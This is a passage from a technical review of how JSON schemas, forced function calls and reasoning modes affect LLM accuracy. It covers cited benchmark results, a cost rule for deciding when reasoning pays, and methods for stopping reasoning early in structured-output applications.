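Part of this recovery probably comes from a shorter schema. The JSON that the models wrote afterwards had three main fields, much like the medium schema, and not the long list in the full one. The medium schema is therefore a fairer comparison, although it comes from a different batch:

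| Model | Medium schema, filled in while reasoning | Similar schema, filled in afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.1% | 56.7% |

Formatting afterwards clearly helped only GPT-4o-mini, the model that had struggled most with longer schemas. For Haiku, shortening the schema was enough.

### Nowhere to reason

GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in Fan's study in free text, but only 10% when forced to answer through a function call, the lowest score in the study. It wrote only the function's arguments, with no reasoning before them. DeepSeek V4 Flash had failed at stock tracking for the same reason.

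When the function call was optional, GPT-4o-mini solved 57% of the problems but called the function in only 8 of 100 replies. GPT-4o also solved 57%, close to its free-text score, and it both wrote text and called the function in 70 of its 100 replies.

A schema can remove the reasoning just as effectively. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when it was told to return only a JSON object containing the answer. Adding a reasoning field raised it to 58.7%. The two Claude models lost little or no accuracy with the answer-only schema, perhaps because they wrote out some working despite the instruction.

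### Small schemas with little or no cost

Yuan and colleagues tried to remove the prompt differences that had complicated earlier comparisons. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks, including mathematics, financial inference and code compilation, and converted one template, which had a reasoning part and an answer part, into JSON, XML and YAML. They applied McNemar's test under several versions of the instructions and combined the p-values. They found that the format had no causal effect on the answers in 43 of 48 scenarios.

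The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of task and format, each counted once at the 5% significance threshold and once at 10%. At the 5% threshold, two pairs showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about one. YAML raised accuracy on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%, and JSON lowered accuracy on tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%.

"No causal effect" is too strong a conclusion, because a test can miss a small difference and GPT-4o already scored at least 94% on three of the tasks. But the result fits Fan's finding that a light schema did not hurt GPT-4o's performance even on much harder problems.

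A larger schema can also work if it leaves room for reasoning throughout. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) built a system that decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. The model returns a whole proof as JSON, in which each goal, each step and the verdict begin with a free-text reasoning field. Canoğlu and Qara chose this design because of Tam and colleagues' findings.

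Averaged over five models, the verdicts from the rich schema were as accurate as those from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on one set of problems and 0.4 to 1.4 points more accurate on three others. Only 34 of 4,085 replies needed a second attempt because of their format. However, the ordinary prompt also produced two fields, so the comparison shows only that a rich schema did not reduce average accuracy relative to a simple one, and leaves open whether it would do so relative to free text. Some differences for individual models were larger than the averages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost about six points on the hardest set and gained more than five on another.

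### Choosing tools in plain language

If JSON interferes with reasoning, an application could also stop using it for function calls. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) had models write a line of thinking, then list every available tool with a yes or no for each. A simple parser then read the list. They tested ten models on 32 messages to a customer service assistant and a mental health assistant. The models chose exactly the right tools in 87.5% of trials with this format, compared with 69.1% with ordinary function calls.

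This method removes the JSON, but it also adds an instruction to think and makes the model consider every tool. The added thinking is probably not the whole explanation, because models that already reason improved too. GPT-5 rose from 86% to 92%, and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B from 72% to 90%. Johnson and colleagues also found that ordinary function calls failed more often when a message needed several tools, which suggests that going through the complete list of tools kept models from overlooking one. A test of whether plain language matters at all would need a JSON object with a reasoning field and a true-or-false field for each tool.

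None of the tools took arguments. In the restaurant example, such a list could select `book_table`, but working out that "seven" means 19:00 would still take another step.

### When a thinking span helps

These results support using a separate thinking span when the model has to work out the values and would otherwise do so inside a long schema or with no room to reason. The evidence for this benefit is strongest for open models on hard problems. Yuan and colleagues also found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

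The strongest models have less to gain. On 133 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text, 91.0% in JSON, and 94.7% in JSON with thinking on. JSON without thinking was seven problems behind free text and five behind JSON with thinking, so Fan treats the benefit of thinking here as only suggestive.

The case is weaker still when the answer is already in the request, as with a name or an order number. Lee and colleagues expect a smaller drop in performance on simple extraction, and they warn against applying their results to function calls, where the format is part of what makes the answer correct. The model also needs enough tokens to finish thinking.

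When the interface doesn't allow thinking, the natural substitute is a short schema that begins with a reasoning field. This worked for GPT-4o and Haiku in ordinary JSON replies, but the open models Lee and colleagues tested still lost accuracy with it. Developers should therefore test it on the model their application will use, especially if the application forces a tool call.

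## Choosing when to reason and how much

To decide whether to leave reasoning on, a developer needs to know only how many results it improves, how many it makes worse, and how much harm a failure does. Running the same requests with and without reasoning gives the first two numbers.

### A rule for turning reasoning on

Let h be the share of requests that the model gets right only with reasoning, and u the share that it gets right only without. L is the cost of a failure, and c is what reasoning adds to the cost of one request, including the wait. Reasoning pays when:

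(h − u) × L > c

In Qi's test of the 1.5B model, 32 tokens of reasoning corrected 60 of the 200 function calls and made 20 correct ones wrong. So h is 0.30 and u is 0.10, a net gain of 20 percentage points, and reasoning is worth using if it costs less than a fifth as much as a failure. If a failed booking costs the restaurant $5, it could spend up to $1 per request on reasoning, and 32 tokens cost a tiny fraction of a cent.

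At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a longer chain of 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents. To recover that, reasoning has to raise the success rate by 0.4 percentage points if each failure costs $5, or by 20 points if each failure costs 10 cents. The delay can matter more than the token cost. In the tumour coding test, answers took over 100 times as long with thinking. When u is larger than h, as it was for palindromes with four worked examples, reasoning isn't worth using even if the tokens are free.

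Both shares are estimates. A rough 95% interval for Qi's gain is 12 to 28 points, and the gain is overstated if the direct-answer prompt partly caused the low starting score.

The rule also assumes that all failures cost the same. Suppose the 60 corrected calls would each have raised an error and cost $1 to retry, while the 20 spoiled calls fail silently and cost $5 each. Reasoning then saves $60 but costs $100, even though accuracy rises by 20 points. When costs differ like this, the developer should multiply h and u by their respective costs before subtracting.

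### Deciding request by request

Always reasoning solved 64% of Qi's requests, and a perfect choice for each request would have solved 74%, so any method of choosing between these two settings could have added at most ten percentage points.

An imperfect method of choosing when to reason can easily do worse than always reasoning. Suppose it skips reasoning on a share x of the requests that reasoning would correct and a share y of those that reasoning would spoil. It does better than always reasoning only if u × y is greater than h × x. With Qi's counts, y must be more than three times x. If the method skips reasoning on 12 of the 60 requests that need it, it must also skip reasoning on more than 12 of the 20 that reasoning would spoil.

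Qi tried to choose with entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about which function to call before it reasons:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the probability of the first token of function k's name, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to 1. H is 0 when one function has probability 1, and 0.69 when two functions each have probability 0.5.

The model's average entropy was lower on requests that reasoning corrected (0.51) than on those it spoiled (0.63), although one might expect reasoning to help most when the model is unsure. The two groups overlapped heavily, however, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Qi also simulated a gate that allowed reasoning only below some level of entropy, and tried every possible level. Even with the level chosen in hindsight, the best gate scored 64.0%, the same as always reasoning.

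Entropy over function names has two weaknesses. It does not measure how hard the arguments are, and in about a quarter of the tasks at least two candidates began with the same token. Qi did not test the model's internal activations as a signal, but they might work better, since *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* used them successfully to predict when a model needs a tool.

The 1.5B model also scored 64.0% with Qi's template, which makes the model begin its reasoning with a function name, although every call now named the right function. The other 36% of calls must have had wrong arguments or been unreadable, compared with 32% that failed in these ways under free reasoning of similar length. The template is most useful where a wrong function does more damage than a wrong argument.

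### Comparing remedies with a direct answer

Li and colleagues tested four remedies for the harm that prompted reasoning did to rule-following. They compared each remedy with prompted reasoning, but a developer who can leave reasoning off needs to know whether the remedy beats answering directly. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover 13 models on IFEval.

| Method | What happens | Average score | Models that beat their direct score |
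|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No reasoning | 63.8% | – |
| Prompted reasoning | The model always reasons | 58.2% | 1 |
| Worked examples | The prompt includes four corrected examples | 49.3% | 2 |
| Self-checking | A second call reviews the answer and may revise it | 62.4% | 7 |
| Self-selection | The model is asked whether reasoning would help | 57.5% | 1 |
| Trained classifier | A separate model predicts whether reasoning will help | 63.1% | 3 |

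None of the remedies beat direct answers on average. Worked examples greatly lowered the scores of most of the open models. For instance, Llama 3.1-70B scored 44.5% with them, about half its score when answering directly.

Self-checking produced the largest real gain, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 63.6% with direct answers to 74.3%. But it needs a second model call, and the study did not include the same check on direct answers, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the gain. On the harder ComplexBench, 10 of 11 models scored lower with self-checking than with direct answers. For rules that a program can test, a validator and a retry are likely to be more reliable than self-checking.

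With self-selection, where the model decides whether to reason, models reasoned in most of the cases where it helped but also in many where it did not. Three Llama models had exactly the same IFEval scores with self-selection as with prompted reasoning, so they probably reasoned nearly every time.

Li and colleagues recommend the classifier, which gained 5 points over prompted reasoning. Most of that gain came from turning reasoning off. On ComplexBench, 11 models using the classifier all scored within a point of their scores without reasoning. The classifier's accuracy of 75% to 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because if reasoning helps with only 15% of prompts, always predicting "no" is right 85% of the time. Every model needs its own classifier, so a developer should first check that choosing perfectly for each prompt would score well above both always reasoning and never reasoning.

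### Effort settings and how models learn them

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of control over reasoning in current models. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 have a switch that turns thinking on or off. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B has low, medium and high effort levels, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS accepts a maximum number of thinking tokens. Commercial models such as GPT-5.6 mostly offer effort levels.

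To learn when to think, a model needs practice both with and without thinking. *When2Think* (2026) represents a direct answer as an empty thinking block, as Qwen3 does, and makes half of the training attempts with thinking and half without. If the model chose from the start, it might almost always think and rarely learn when a direct answer is enough. After training, the model chooses whether to think.

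Other methods train a model to reason less. Ning and colleagues had models answer each mathematics problem several times, then trained them to imitate the shortest correct answer or to prefer it to longer and wrong ones. They also tried reinforcement learning.

Training a model to reason more briefly about mathematics can also shorten its reasoning about function calls. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on about 1,300 pairs of long and shortened chains, all from mathematics problems. On the original function-calling sets of the Berkeley leaderboard, its thinking became 17% shorter and its accuracy fell slightly from 88.3% to 88.0%. On the live sets, its thinking became 10.5% shorter and its accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.6%.

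### Leaving the choice to a model or router

Ning and colleagues compared three ways to choose a reasoning mode for each question without further training. The prompt can let the model select a mode as it answers. A router can estimate the question's difficulty and select a mode based on that. Or the model can start without thinking and switch to thinking if its token probabilities suggest low confidence. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics, science and programming.

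| Model | Never thinks | Always thinks | Model chooses | Router chooses | Switches when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18.7% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 14.0% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.4% | 40.9% | 47.6% | 44.1% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% | 36.4% | 32.9% | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 27.0% | 51.5% | 46.3% | 39.2% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 75.8% |
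| Kimi K2.5 | 72.3% | 73.9% | 80.8% | 77.8% | 74.5% |

Letting the model choose whether to think was more accurate than both fixed settings for three of the six models and less accurate than the better fixed setting for the other three. These results are better than those Li and colleagues found for self-selection, perhaps because most of these models are larger and all have a thinking mode. Even where self-selection reduced accuracy, it could save many tokens. For example, gpt-oss-20B scored 3.5 points lower than with constant thinking but used 4,000 tokens per question instead of 19,700.

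None of the five test sets requires a function call or a record that fits a schema. The closest to structured output is LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.6% with constant thinking and 35.9% without. Its long replies may have hit a length limit, so that gap isn't good evidence about how reasoning affects code.

A structured application often has an advantage over these general routers because its developer knows which types of request to expect, and the type can matter a lot. In Oh and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, closing the thinking block immediately slightly improved calls to one of several functions. When a request needed several calls at once, the same change cut accuracy from 93.5% to 79.5% with one function available and from 90.5% to 83.0% with several. On the smaller live sets, the corresponding drops were from 87.5% to 37.5% and from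 79.2% to 45.8%. The restaurant could test leaving thinking off for a plain booking and turning it on when a customer wants to cancel one table and book another.

Reasoning can help even when the answer is short. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two replies, a task where the output is just one of two labels. Thinking raised the 4B model's average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt without thinking raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used eight times as much computation.

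Safety questions were an exception. On these, the 4B model scored 84.2% without thinking, 87.7% with thinking, and 95.3% without thinking but with written criteria for a good reply. By analogy, when a coding task depends on a policy, writing the policy into the prompt may work better than adding more reasoning.

### Right answers that turn wrong

If models often find the right answer and then change it, shorter reasoning should help. Caldarella and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by stopping the reasoning once the model's answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps.

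| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Right answer found, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops by itself | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for five steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Same answer for two steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

They conclude that early stopping reduces wasted reasoning but doesn't prevent harmful overthinking. The last column is hard to accept, though. By their definition, accuracy plus the share of lost answers equals the share of questions the model answered correctly at some point. That sum is 76.6% for full chains and 82.7% for the five-step rule, but a shortened chain can't contain more right answers than the full one. The rates for early stopping must come from different chains or a different calculation. The accuracy column still shows that this kind of stopping didn't help. Under the two-step rule, reasoning became 70% shorter and accuracy fell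 by 3.3 points.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) later reduced the role of luck in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* by stopping each chain at many points and generating 16 answers at each. On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after accuracy had first peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9 points below the peak. The loss was 17 points on multiple-choice science questions and less than 2 on a set of school mathematics problems. Even with 16 answers per point, choosing the highest of many noisy estimates exaggerates the peak and therefore the loss.

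They also calculated the best possible result for each strategy at a given average number of tokens. Perfect early stopping did at least as well as a perfect token limit set for each question, which did at least as well as a perfect choice between full thinking and none. This ranking follows from the definitions, since each strategy includes every option of the less flexible ones, so it doesn't show that early stopping works best in practice.

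Practical methods fall well short of that ideal. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) compared ten of them on five models, and none was consistently best. Stopping at the wrong point can give worse results than either full thinking or none. On factual questions with short answers, Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9% with full thinking, 52.4% with none and 46.5% with DEER, which stops when the model seems confident of its answer.

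Their results also suggest that a short list of possible answers doesn't protect a model from harmful overthinking. After a right answer, later attempts on the same chain failed 10% to 17% of the time on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, but less than 10% of the time on mathematics problems with free-form answers. Lucky early guesses probably explain some of this difference, and the subjects differ too.

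### Early stopping for structured output

In the November comparison, models that were forced to stop reasoning sometimes continued to reason in the visible answer. This matters especially for function calls because the extra text can break a parser, so constrained decoding is worth considering when reasoning is stopped early.

The other problem is that the first few tokens of an answer can have high probabilities before the model is ready to answer. Several methods generate these tokens and stop reasoning if their probabilities are high. On programming tasks, Nguyen and colleagues found that the first 20 tokens were often just imports and a function declaration, which are easy to predict whether or not the solution is right, so they allowed 100 tokens instead. Function calls are likely to have the same problem, because the opening bracket and field names are nearly certain. The probabilities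 of the argument values should be more informative.

ThinkBrake, the method that Oh and colleagues developed, avoids sample answers. At the end of each sentence, it compares the most likely next token with the marker that closes the thinking block, and stops if:

log(p(next token) / p(end of thinking)) ≤ τ

With τ at 0.1, the usual setting, reasoning stops once continuing is at most about 10% more likely than ending. The evaluation covered six models, using requests that needed several calls at once and tests of choosing tools. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average rose from 84.3% to 86.6% with 23% fewer thinking tokens, and Phi-4-Reasoning gained 0.4 points. The other four models lost between 0.4 and 4.7 points. Some of the test sets are so small that a single request can move the average by a point, so only the larger changes are informative. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which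 many commercial services don't provide for the chain of thought.

Lowering the token limit on the whole reply is the easiest way to shorten reasoning, but the most dangerous for structured output. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of how models make environmental decisions, first used tight limits to get quick choices. About 95% of the replies from two reasoning models were unparseable because the models ran out of tokens before answering. The study then let them finish reasoning and extracted the choice with a second call that used a schema. This produced a usable answer in at least 96% of cases for every affected model.
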